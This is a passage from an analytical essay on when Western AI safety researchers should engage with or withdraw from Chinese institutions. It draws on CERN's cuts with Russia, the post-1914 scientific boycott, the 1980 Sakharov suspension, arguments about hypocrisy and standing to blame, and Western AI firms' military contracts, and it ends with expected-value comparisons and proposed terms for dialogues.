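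Cutting ties may instead push scientists into work for the Russian state. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist from Dubna who works in Hamburg, warned in Physics Today that young Russians shut out of CERN might turn to military work. In February 2026 the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences told RIA Novosti that a job program for physicists returning from CERN would start that year. He said they could help with Russia's large facilities, including a new collider at Dubna. He claimed a great many had already come back but gave no figure.

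Emigration takes skills away from Russia, and CERN encouraged it by letting Russians stay if they changed employers. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled newspaper, used public researcher profiles to identify at least 2,500 scientists who had left Russia in the first two years of the war. This count is a minimum because many researchers never update their profiles. Most had stronger reasons to leave than a canceled grant, such as the draft and the new censorship laws. A Western institution that wants to deny the Russian government skilled people would probably achieve more by hiring them than by ending a collaboration.

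There is no sign that the cuts influenced the Russian government. In September 2022, after nearly all the Western measures except CERN's final one, it mobilized reservists and declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Its foreign ministry called CERN's decision politicized and unacceptable. Far heavier economic sanctions did not stop the war either, so there was little reason to expect scientific cuts to do so. The organizations also gave Moscow nothing specific to do. MIT named no condition for returning, and the university association required suspended members to comply again with "European values", a condition that no particular act by a Russian rector could meet.

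Condemnation does not depend on Moscow's response, but it has to be clear, and it is more believable if the speaker gives something up. CERN and its partners gave up Russian contributions of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running experiments and 50 million in equipment, along with colleagues they had worked with for 30 years. But CERN's condemnation is not very clear, because it excludes a university in Novosibirsk while keeping ties with an institute next door to a missile bureau.

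The desire to protect one's own name is easiest to see in CERN's author lists. In spring 2023 the experiments stopped printing the names of Russian institutes on their papers, although scientists from those institutes still worked on the experiments. The change withheld nothing from the Russian army, but it spared Ukrainian co-authors from being listed beside universities whose rectors had praised the invasion. That is a decent reason for it, and closer to avoiding an insult than to avoiding moral taint.

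The cuts therefore worked mainly as condemnation and as a way to protect the organizations' reputations. Anyone who ends an AI safety dialogue for these reasons should say so. If they claim to be changing a government's policy, people will judge the decision by whether the policy changes, and it probably won't.

### What science lost after 1914

The best measurement of the harm done by breaking scientific ties comes from the First World War. In October 1914, 93 German scholars and artists, including Max Planck, signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. Some later said they had not seen the text. After the war, the victors' academies founded an International Research Council and excluded German and Austrian scientists until 1926.

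In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger measured how often scientists in three camps (the Allies, the Central Powers and the neutral countries) cited recent work from outside their own camp. Those citations dropped after 1914. Paper titles from different camps also became less alike, which suggests that ideas were traveling less.

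To find out whether this hurt research, they compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading foreign work before the war with scientists in fields that had relied on leading domestic work. Both groups lived through the war, but only the first lost an important source of ideas. Relative to the second group, the first published fewer papers in top journals after 1914, produced less Nobel-nominated research, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The drop was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

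The boycott hurt scientists in the countries that imposed it as well as in Russia. The damage appears to depend on how good the lost research is, which matters for AI because China produces a great deal of leading AI research, while Russia produces little.

The study cannot fully separate the effects of the boycott from those of the war, when journals often failed to arrive. Today a Russian physicist can download a new paper from Geneva within minutes, but she has lost the use of the accelerator there and the conversations with colleagues who work on it. Cutting ties in AI research would likewise leave published papers available, and would mostly affect unpublished test results, shared methods and the chance to ask a colleague what went wrong.

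### The Sakharov suspension of 1980

American scientists faced a similar decision in January 1980, when the Soviet government sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile in the closed city of Gorky after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan. Sakharov was a foreign associate of the US National Academy of Sciences. In February the academy suspended its joint symposia and workshops with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for six months, and it later extended the suspension. It let individual scientists decide whether to travel or receive visitors. Thousands of Western scientists went further and pledged to stop cooperating with the Soviet Union over the treatment of Sakharov and two imprisoned colleagues, Yuri Orlov and Anatoly Shcharansky.

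The academy treated arms control differently. That year it set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which in 1981 began regular private meetings with a group from the Soviet academy whose symposia it was boycotting. The Pugwash conferences also continued. By 1986 the Soviet academy was letting American scientists from a private environmental group place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, which showed that Moscow could accept monitoring on its own soil.

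The suspension did not free Sakharov quickly. The two academies signed a new exchange agreement in 1986 while he was still in Gorky. Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow that December, but Gorbachev's own reforms had much more to do with that decision than the suspension did. The Soviet academy never expelled Sakharov, and foreign protests may have helped to dissuade it, but this is hard to prove.

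Someone who runs an AI safety dialogue can divide its activities as the academy did. A joint chemistry symposium mainly benefited chemistry, so suspending it was a reasonable way to protest, but talks on preventing nuclear war mattered more as relations worsened. A conversation about how to recognize an accident with a military AI system resembles those talks, while a jointly funded project on more efficient training resembles the chemistry symposium.

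### What could trigger a withdrawal

The decisions about ties with Russia suggest three triggers for ending AI safety contacts: an event such as an invasion, a public act by the partner institution, and proof that someone has misused joint work. Organizers who agree on their triggers beforehand will not have to argue about principles during a crisis.

| Trigger | An example | Response | What would reopen contact |
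|---|---|---|---|
| An event | China attacks Taiwan | End ceremonies, joint funding and technical projects; keep a small private channel on AI accidents and misuse | An end to the fighting, on terms the organizers have named |
| A public act by the partner | A university punishes a scientist for what she said at a dialogue, or advertises a safety project as support for a police system | Suspend dealings with the university; go on inviting its staff | The university reinstates her or withdraws the claim |
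| Proof of misuse | A contract shows that police use a method from a joint project | End the project and share nothing more with the laboratory | Evidence that the use has stopped and that the laboratory has changed its controls |

MIT could act within a day because an event is quick to recognize. But deciding which events should count is difficult. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, MIT kept its Skoltech program, and CERN gave JINR observer status that September. Organizers should therefore name the specific events that would end a dialogue. A phrase like "a serious deterioration in relations" would leave them to argue later about what qualifies, and could let a tariff end the dialogue. An event trigger also won't deter anyone, since losing a workshop on model testing is too small a penalty to change a government's decision to invade.

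One advantage of using a public act as the trigger for cutting ties is that the partner itself did it, but the government may have coerced the partner. If Beijing told Chinese universities to endorse a military operation, nearly all of them would do so on the same day, and the statements would show only that the party controls the universities, which everyone already knew. Chinese scientific societies took only a few days to line up against NeurIPS in March 2026. A trigger that every Chinese partner would set off at once is in effect an event trigger. Acts that concern the engagement itself, such as retaliation against a participant, are more useful triggers because the university has some choice and can put things right.

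Proof of misuse is the fairest ground for cutting ties, because it concerns harm from the joint work and penalizes the people responsible, but it is also the slowest to establish. Hryn'ova and other critics have used public documents to press their case about JINR for years, and CERN's council has still not accepted it. Misuse inside a police ministry may never appear in a public document. Organizers can therefore require less evidence to pause a project than to end it. Given a credible document, such as a procurement notice or a paper with a police co-author, they could stop sharing code and data for 60 days while the partner explains, and end the project if the explanation is unsatisfactory.

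Whichever trigger they choose, organizers should decide what happens if they cannot agree. CERN kept working with JINR because their agreement renewed automatically and many governments preferred not to vote. An agreement on joint technical work could instead lapse after two years unless both sides renew it, so that abstaining would end the cooperation. Automatic renewal is safer for a crisis channel, because the participants are most likely to quarrel just when they need it.

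### Where China differs

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 forced foreign universities to decide whether to cut ties. The main objections to China concern conduct that has gone on for years, such as mass detention in Xinjiang, and no single event there forced a similar decision. Critics who want scientists to leave Chinese partners over surveillance therefore need a trigger tied to an institution or a project, because one that depends on a sudden event might never apply. An attack on Taiwan would make the two cases much more similar.

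Western AI researchers would also lose more by cutting ties with China. They lost little when they stopped going to Moscow, where Putin still holds his AI conference. But Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models, so a safety dialogue without them would leave out many of the systems that worry its participants. Cutting ties would also be a weaker penalty. Russian physicists had no substitute for CERN's collider, whereas Chinese AI researchers have their own conferences and laboratories, and far more computing power than Russia has.

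Chinese scientists probably could not publish an equivalent of the 2022 open letter during a war over Taiwan. Russian scientists could still sign theirs in the war's first days, before the censorship law, and foreign organizations could cite the signatures when they exempted individuals. Organizers who waited for Chinese scientists to dissent publicly before exempting them would probably exempt nobody. They could instead follow CERN, which judged Russians by where they worked and did not ask their views on the war. That rule let about 90 people continue their work at CERN. A Chinese scientist could use it only if a foreign university hired her and Beijing let her leave.

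## The double-standard objection

An institution that loses foreign partners because it works for the military or police can answer that many of those partners do the same. Chinese officials have given this answer for years. In May 2014, a week after American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking, China's Internet Media Research Center published a report called *The United States' Global Surveillance Record*. It relied heavily on documents that Edward Snowden had leaked to Western newspapers, and accused the United States of spying on the whole world, including its allies. In September 2020 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed international rules on data security and complained about a country that went after other countries' companies in the name of security. His proposal asks states to oppose mass surveillance of other states, but has no matching rule about surveillance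 of a government's own citizens, which is what worries foreigners about Xinjiang.

The objection has three versions, and each needs a different answer. Some people say that critics who have military or surveillance ties themselves lack the standing to blame anyone. Others say that similar conduct should be treated the same way, no matter who is judging it. A third group says that American lists can't serve as a neutral measure because they name only foreign organizations.

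### Who may blame whom

Someone lacks standing to blame when the blame is out of place coming from her, even if it is deserved. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that everyone has an interest in being safe from moral criticism. A hypocrite who blames others for a fault she has also committed denies them that protection while keeping it for herself, and so treats their interests as less important than her own.

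In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller define a hypocrite as someone who is to blame for breaking a norm and who, without good reason, is disposed to blame others but not herself for breaking it. In their example, Jeff and Kate both cheat on the law school entrance exam, and Jeff then reproaches Kate for it. Fritz and Miller argue that the right to blame rests on the equality of persons, and that someone who exempts herself rejects that equality and so forfeits the right.

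Jeff's record affects whether he may reproach Kate, but she still cheated. Similarly, if a Pentagon contractor says that a Beijing laboratory sold the police a system for tracking Uyghurs, the contractor's own record has no bearing on whether the sale happened. A university deciding whether to work with the laboratory needs a copy of the sales contract, and can use it without sharing the accuser's indignation. Macalester Bell, who denies that hypocrites lose their standing to blame, wrote that we can learn from the morally corrupt as well as from the pure. Fritz and Miller answer that the value of blame is separate from the right to express it. Both sides can therefore accept that a hypocrite's accusation may be true and worth hearing.

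Criticism from someone with a double standard may also need more checking than usual. *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* argues that when a critic lacks standing, we have reason to suspect that her blame is inaccurate or out of proportion. Bloomfield argues in *The Character of the Hypocrite* that habitual hypocrites are unreliable witnesses about other people as well as themselves. OpenAI, for example, was a competitor with government contracts of its own when it complained about Zhipu's state backing, so a reader should look for the Chinese documents behind the complaint.

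The charge of hypocrisy applies only to critics who break the norm they accuse others of breaking, and some do not. Senator Cotton objected to Tsinghua's defense laboratories, but nothing suggests he thinks universities in general should avoid defense research. His norm is that Americans should not help a rival's army, and he can support his own army without breaking it. However, a norm about American advantage gives a scientist in Montreal or Singapore no moral reason to avoid Tsinghua. Cotton would be more open to the charge if he condemned mass surveillance as such, since in 2015 he introduced a bill to prolong the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

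A critic can regain the standing to blame others without a spotless record. Fritz and Miller imagine Nina, who keeps lying out of weakness and feels awful every time. She is not a hypocrite, because she judges herself as she judges others. On this account, a professor who takes Pentagon money and openly condemns herself for it could still blame a colleague at Tsinghua. Fritz and Miller (2021) describe a rival account, on which standing depends on whether the critic takes the norm seriously. The professor would have a weaker claim to standing on that account, because she keeps renewing the grant.

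### What Western participants build for the state

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and all four have worked for the American military, though the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in 2026. Palantir, a data analysis company, did not sign, but in 2024 it agreed to supply Anthropic's model Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies.

| Company | Military and intelligence work | Surveillance and policing |
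|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Pentagon contract of up to $200 million (2025) and a further deal in 2026 | Says the 2026 deal rules out mass domestic surveillance |
| Anthropic | Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024; a Pentagon contract of up to $200 million, which the Pentagon canceled in 2026 | Allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and some collection; forbade mass surveillance of Americans |
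| Google | A Pentagon contract of up to $200 million (2025); models for classified systems (2026) | Shares a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government |
| Microsoft | A share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion | Israeli military intelligence kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its cloud |
| Palantir | An army agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years | Software that helps the US immigration agency find people to deport |

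According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. In 2018, after a staff revolt over Project Maven, a program to analyze drone footage, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025.

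Anthropic's ties are the best documented, because the company sued the government. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out facts that neither side disputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's rules for military customers allowed intelligence work and offensive cyber operations. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was labeling the company a supply chain risk.

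These two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Outsiders have similar difficulty checking how customers use Zhipu's models, which Zhipu says it forbids them to use for surveillance that violates privacy. The American limit on surveillance also protects only Americans. It does not protect Iranian or Chinese citizens, just as Wang Yi's rule against spying on other states does not protect Uyghurs.

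The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites reports linking Claude to the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In March the Pentagon was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran, according to the Washington Post and The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. By 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was saying the department no longer used Claude for war activities. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic refused to allow "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in Lin's order.

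American universities have military ties too. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year, and since 2019 it has run an AI program with the Air Force. Some military funding pays for research close to AI safety. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, chose Intel and Georgia Tech to lead work on making machine-learning systems harder to deceive. Not every Western participant has taken military funding. Geoffrey Hinton left the United States for Canada in 1987 partly to avoid it.

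### Whether the cases are alike

A critic who hasn't done what she condemns can still apply a double standard. Bloomfield gives the example of a judge who holds two similar defendants to different standards, which is unjust even though the judge is not a hypocrite. Fritz and Miller go further and say that a person who blames everyone except a favorite also loses standing to blame others. A Dutch professor with no military funding who condemns Tsinghua and excuses MIT should therefore tell her listeners what relevant difference she sees between them.

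Some critics of engagement do oppose their own government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a Michael Sobolik among those who filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 22 April 2026. He is probably the Hudson Institute's China specialist, who objected to the Sanders panel held a week later.

People often cite Western courts' ability to check abuse as a difference. In August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the U.S. government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company suing the People's Liberation Army and winning, although Chinese courts sometimes rule against private organizations. In 2020, for example, a Hangzhou court ordered a safari park to delete a visitor's facial data.

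But the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that label by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November.

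Courts may be less help to the people under surveillance, who don't have Anthropic's lawyers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency in 2015 over its interception of internet traffic. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 because hearing it would have exposed state secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to take it up in 2023. American courts are much more independent than Chinese ones, but in this case their independence did little to protect Wikipedia's readers.

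Newspapers have sometimes done more. Two years after Snowden's leaks, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported on the Palestinian calls that the Israeli unit stored with Microsoft, and seven weeks later Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. Both successes came late. The phone records program had run in secret for more than a decade, and the Israeli unit had used Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Snowden faces criminal charges in the United States and has lived in Russia since 2013. Foreign journalists have also published leaked police files from Xinjiang, but no Chinese newspaper could have printed them and then pressed the government to change the law.

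Staff can refuse to do the work. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, and the company let the contract lapse. In 2024, however, Google fired about 50 people after protests over its contract with Israel. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. At the start of May the Pentagon still had its agreement to use Google's models in classified systems. So employees of an American laboratory can openly oppose the Pentagon in court, which matters a good deal, but their employer may go on working for it. A Chinese engineer who sided against the police in court would risk far more than her job, so we can infer little about what Chinese staff think from their silence.

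The most persuasive difference is in the scale and targets of surveillance. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office found that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Nothing in the record of the American companies above matches a surveillance system that helped police detain members of an ethnic group on that scale. Palantir's immigration work is the hard case for this distinction, because it also helps the state find and lock up people. Many of those people can go before a judge, but in March 2025 the government flew more than a hundred Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador without a hearing.

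Comparing by scale gives a different result for military work. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so no Chinese company's language model has a public record of wartime use like Claude's in Iran. Someone whose family is killed in a mistaken airstrike has no more redress than a detainee in Xinjiang, and will not care that the software's developer opposed autonomous weapons.

The demand for equal treatment is therefore a strong reply to critics who object to all military ties, but a weak one to critics who object to the persecution in Xinjiang. A Canadian could still reasonably help the American army and refuse to help the Chinese one because Canada is an American ally, but she would be taking a side in a rivalry and should not present her choice as a rule about which institutions are acceptable. The reason to avoid a laboratory that helps the police single out a minority does not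 depend on alliances, and it would apply equally to an American laboratory that did so.

### American lists and an American company

The claim that American lists name only foreign organizations is nearly right. The Entity List and the 1260H list are aimed at foreign organizations, while the SDN List has included a few Americans, such as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. China's lists are also aimed mainly at foreign organizations. Its commerce ministry keeps an "unreliable entities" list for foreign companies, and the first two added, in 2023, were Lockheed Martin and a division of Raytheon.

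In 2026, Washington did use such measures against an American AI company. Hegseth gave Anthropic a supply chain designation "historically reserved for foreign adversaries", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department also barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, the Congressional Research Service reports.

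This is better evidence for the objection than for the claim that American officials apply their rules to everyone. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon feared Anthropic's restrictions on Claude. On either account, the dispute was partly about Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans, so a foreign university that treated the label as a sign of a surveillance tie would have drawn the opposite of the correct conclusion. The label also did not reflect one settled view within the American government, since civilian agencies got a 40 percent discount on Claude in October (Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026)).

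The facts behind a particular listing can still be accurate. Chinese procurement notices and the United Nations findings also provide evidence about Xinjiang, and neither depends on whom Washington regards as an adversary. A checker who wants to be fair needs to look for the same kinds of document about an American partner, because no American blacklist will prompt her to.

### Tsinghua and MIT side by side

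Max Tegmark of MIT and Xue Lan of Tsinghua both spoke on the Sanders panel, but Cotton objected only to Tsinghua.

| Question | Tsinghua | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| What does it build? | Military AI, in a laboratory that a vice president of the university described in 2018; few details are public | Radar, missile defense, surveillance sensors and AI tools, mostly at Lincoln Laboratory |
| For whom? | The science and technology commission of China's top military body | The US Defense Department, including the Air Force |
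| Against whom? | Presumably foreign armed forces; outsiders can't tell who else | Foreign armed forces, and people abroad whom American intelligence watches |
| With what redress? | Almost none against the army; Tsinghua dismissed Xu Zhangrun after he criticized Xi | Americans can sue, though secrecy often defeats them; foreigners abroad rarely can; staff can protest openly |
| How near to the safety work? | Far from Xue's policy institute; possibly close to engineers who work on reliable AI | Lincoln Laboratory is separate from Tegmark's department; the Air Force program is close to some campus AI research |

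The two columns are very similar except for redress. Cotton said Tsinghua hosts several defense research laboratories, and MIT runs one of the largest in the United States. If a military laboratory elsewhere in the university is a reason not to listen to Xue, it is also a reason not to listen to Tegmark. It is a poor reason in both cases, since neither man's work on AI risk would help the laboratory.

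Redress is a real difference between MIT and Tsinghua. After students and staff protested in 1969, MIT decided to give up the laboratory that designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, and the laboratory became independent in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, so the protesters won only part of what they wanted. Nobody could organize such a campaign at Tsinghua today.

Readers can't use the table to judge which university does more harm. MIT publishes its accounts and Lincoln Laboratory describes many of its projects, while Tsinghua's military work is mostly secret, so MIT's column is fuller partly because MIT is more open. Counting entries would therefore make the more secretive university look less harmful. There is also no common unit for comparing a missile defense radar with an AI system whose purpose is unknown. The judgment also depends heavily on which army one expects to fight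 an unjust war, and readers in Taipei and Tehran may disagree about that.

Comparing SenseTime with Palantir would also give a different result, and the question about targets would matter most. The US government accuses SenseTime of supplying facial recognition for mass detention on ethnic and religious grounds, while Palantir helps find people who the government says have no right to stay in the country. Both companies warrant close scrutiny from anyone planning a joint project, but the accusation against SenseTime is much graver, and the people affected in that case have far less chance of getting before a judge.

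## Weighing an engagement and setting its terms

Someone who has assessed a Chinese institute by the same standards she would apply to MIT still has to decide whether to meet its staff and on what conditions. Several organizations have published relevant advice, but most of it concerns harm to participants or their universities. Very little of it helps readers judge how much a meeting would raise a rival government's standing.

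### What the published guidance covers

The closest advice comes from a 2023 report on AI safety dialogues by Guest and colleagues. They warned that discussing how powerful AI could become might make participants keener to build it, and that participants might give away technical knowledge. Safety advocates could also lose influence at home if people thought they were helping an adversary or running a private foreign policy. This last risk would harm the participants' own reputations. The report's list of harms does not include making a government look more responsible than it is.

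In *Resisting Chinese Government Efforts to Undermine Academic Freedom Abroad* (2019), a 12-point code of conduct, Human Rights Watch asks universities to publish all their Chinese government funding every year, to refuse Confucius Institutes (language and culture centers backed by the Chinese state), and to agree on academic freedom in writing before starting an exchange program. These points protect what people on campus can say, and none of them concerns the respectability a partner gains. Human Rights Watch wants universities to apply the same principles to any government that threatens academic freedom, which partly answers the charge of a double standard. In its *Testimony to the US House Committee on Education and the Workforce* (2023), the organization complained that many university leaders still did not look for such threats and that some feared losing Chinese money or access.

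The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) apply to AI companies directly and to universities only by analogy. Under the Principles, a company whose partner commits abuses should use whatever influence it has to stop the abuses. If it has too little influence and can't get more, it should consider leaving, after checking whether its departure would hurt people. A company that stays should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm, and should accept "any consequences – reputational, financial or legal". This covers reputational damage, but again only to the company itself.

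More recent writers come closer to sharing the critics' worry. *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), by the Royal Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, drops the two bodies' earlier assumption that science diplomacy serves the common good. It describes science diplomacy as a tool that countries and organizations use for their own aims, good or bad, and tells scientists to scrutinize their partners' intentions. Writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel favored talks but said both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as delaying binding rules or looking like a "responsible power".

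Legislators and regulators have mostly focused on concerns other than legitimacy. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), congressional committees want American universities to vet Chinese partners more carefully because research might reach China's military. England's university regulator has concentrated on free speech.

### A statement or a workshop

Suppose an institute in London could meet a Chinese research institute to discuss how to test whether AI models help people make biological weapons. They could end the meeting with a public statement, or they could hold a closed workshop and publish only the subject, the funders and the participants' names.

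One way to compare these plans is by expected value, which means multiplying each possible result by its chance and adding up the gains and losses. All the numbers here are invented. Let a real improvement in how developers test their models be worth 1,000 units, and let an undeserved rise in the Chinese government's standing cost 30. The public statement has a 0.02 chance of the improvement and a 0.5 chance of the cost:

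0.02 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 − 15 = 5

The closed workshop halves the chance of the improvement, because fewer developers hear about the proposals, but it cuts the chance of the cost to 0.1:

0.01 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 30 = 10 − 3 = 7

The workshop scores higher, even though its expected safety gain is only half the statement's. Choosing the statement would add 10 more units of safety but confer 12 more units of legitimacy. Someone who took up this work to prevent a catastrophe may dislike that result, and a small change in one guess would reverse it.

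| Chance that the statement improves safety (the workshop's is half) | Net value of the statement | Net value of the workshop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −10 | −0.5 | Neither |
| 0.01 | −5 | 2 | Workshop |
| 0.02 | 5 | 7 | Workshop |
| 0.024 | 9 | 9 | A tie |
| 0.04 | 25 | 17 | Statement |

Nobody can tell a 2 percent chance from a 3 percent chance in a matter like this, so people can't decide by arithmetic alone. The arithmetic does help identify what two people disagree about. If one puts the chance at 4 percent and the other at 1 percent, they will recommend different plans even if they agree entirely about China.

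Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible subjects for official US–China talks on AI safety. Former officials who had taken part in government dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. People who work on unofficial AI safety dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every subject. They may know something the former officials don't, but they also have an interest in believing that dialogue works. An organizer should therefore get at least one estimate from somebody who has watched such talks fail.

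The available testimony about success has the same weakness. The claim that governments have drawn on the IDAIS statements came from one of the founders. Brookings' *From Geneva* says the Washington think tank's own long-running dialogue with Tsinghua explored subjects before the two governments had settled their positions. That claim is believable, but it does not identify a decision that the dialogue changed.

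Engagements can also combine private discussion with public disclosure. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of an off-the-record meeting in Beijing on the digital economy, the eighth in a series. The organizers published the delegates' names and joint recommendations but not the discussion. This lets critics see who met whom, and it lets participants try out ideas without having them reported in the press.

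The sum doesn't count the insult that an exile may feel on seeing the list of names, or the damage to participants' careers that Guest and colleagues describe. Another 5 units of harm would cancel the statement's advantage over staying at home.

### Whether a large enough catastrophe would excuse any partner

The main objection to this method is that it can justify working with anyone. Suppose preventing human extinction is worth 10 million units, and a project with a police laboratory has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing it. The expected gain is 100 units. If the project also improves the laboratory's system for tracking an ethnic minority, and the organizer puts that harm at 90 units, then by this method she should go ahead. Anyone who thinks 90 is too low can raise it, but a defender of the project can also raise the value of survival. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances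 of enormous results decide everything.

Part of the answer is to compare the project with the next best one instead of with doing nothing. If a university with no police work offers a chance nine-tenths as good, working with it is worth 90 with no harm to subtract, while the police laboratory's project is worth 10. The size of the catastrophe raises the value of both projects, so it doesn't justify choosing the worse partner. But this comparison doesn't help when only the police laboratory has the model or expertise that matters.

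Some acts are ruled out whatever the stakes. The closest support in the published guidance is the United Nations principle that companies should treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance, wherever they operate. Companies are not supposed to weigh legal compliance against profit. Under the usual standard in international law, which the principle's commentary also cites, aiding a crime means knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on it. Supplying a tracking system might meet that standard, but signing a text on AI risk falls far short of it.

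An organizer could reasonably rule out four acts before doing any arithmetic:

- Building, improving or repairing a system that the partner uses to pick out or detain people for their ethnicity, religion or opinions. The people detained would pay for a benefit that may never arrive, and nobody has asked them.
- Using blood samples, camera images or other data taken from people who could not refuse. The project would repeat the original wrong, and researchers can nearly always find other data.
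- Giving a government information that identifies a critic, or telling it what a participant said in confidence. The person trusted the organizer, and nobody can undo an arrest by apologizing.
- Stating publicly that abuses did not happen, or that a partner had no part in them, while knowing otherwise. This wrongs the victims, and it would also ruin the organizer's word on AI risk, which is most of what she has to offer.

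Meeting people, sharing a platform and signing a text are not on the list, even when the partner is unpleasant, because their harm depends on who is watching and what those people conclude. That harm should be weighed against the benefits of the engagement. Some cases will be borderline. For example, if a police laboratory's language model would help a terrorist grow a pathogen, a foreign researcher may tell the laboratory how to block those answers, as long as the fix does not improve its tracking system.

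If the rule had an exception for large enough disasters, as a critic might propose, the exception would apply every time and the rule would protect nobody, because people in this field can describe almost any project as helping to prevent extinction. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people's rights limit what others may do to them even for a good cause, but he left open whether avoiding a "catastrophic moral horror" could justify crossing that limit. Perhaps it could, if someone knew that the horror was coming and that only this act would stop it. The organizer of a meeting on AI safety never knows that. She can only guess at a small chance, and she is usually judging her own project.

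### Terms and how well they have held

Conditions can change which of the two plans is better. If good terms lowered the statement's chance of causing legitimacy harm from 0.5 to 0.4, its net value would rise from 5 to 8, which is higher than the workshop's.

| Term | Possible wording | Harm it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No institutional logos | "Neither institution will use the other's name or logo in publicity without written consent." | The partner advertises the meeting as an endorsement |
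| Disclosed funding | "We will publish every funder and amount before the meeting." | Observers suspect that somebody bought the conclusions |
| Freedom to criticize | "Participants may criticize either institution or any government in public and keep their place." | Participants stay silent about abuses to keep their access |
| Fixed review date | "This agreement ends after two years unless both sides renew it in writing." | The partnership continues out of habit after the facts have changed |
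| Written grounds for leaving | "We will suspend the project if any of the following happens." | The organizers argue about principles in a crisis, or never leave |

A ban on logos is meant to show that people are attending as individuals. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences' rule that scientists spoke only for themselves. The rule lasted, but it did not convince everyone that the participants were independent. Guest and colleagues note that the Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, and that Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash for fear of being attacked for dealing with communist stooges. A logo ban today would also leave employers' names on the list of signatories, so it would be more useful for limiting the partner's advertising than for proving anyone's independence.

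Pugwash also suggests that disclosing a funder may not be enough to protect credibility. Much of its early money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism. His involvement was public, and the conferences were named after his birthplace in Nova Scotia, where the first one met. Guest and colleagues write that the conferences still seem to have lost credibility in the United States because of him, and they therefore recommend finding funders without a known political side.

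King's College London had a similar experience. Its Lau China Institute bears a donor's name, so readers could easily learn that it had taken private money. In July 2024 the campaign group UK-China Transparency reported that the institute had received substantial donations from someone connected to the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that cultivates influence outside the party. King's replied that its institutes work independently of donors and that donations do not influence the focus of their research. *Who Pays the Price for Managing China-Related Risks in UK Universities?*, a paper from the London defense think tank RUSI, accepts that nobody can trace a direct effect of such money on research, but treats the uncertainty as a risk to a university's reputation. Disclosing funding lets critics examine it, so organizers still need a good answer to the questions critics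 raise.

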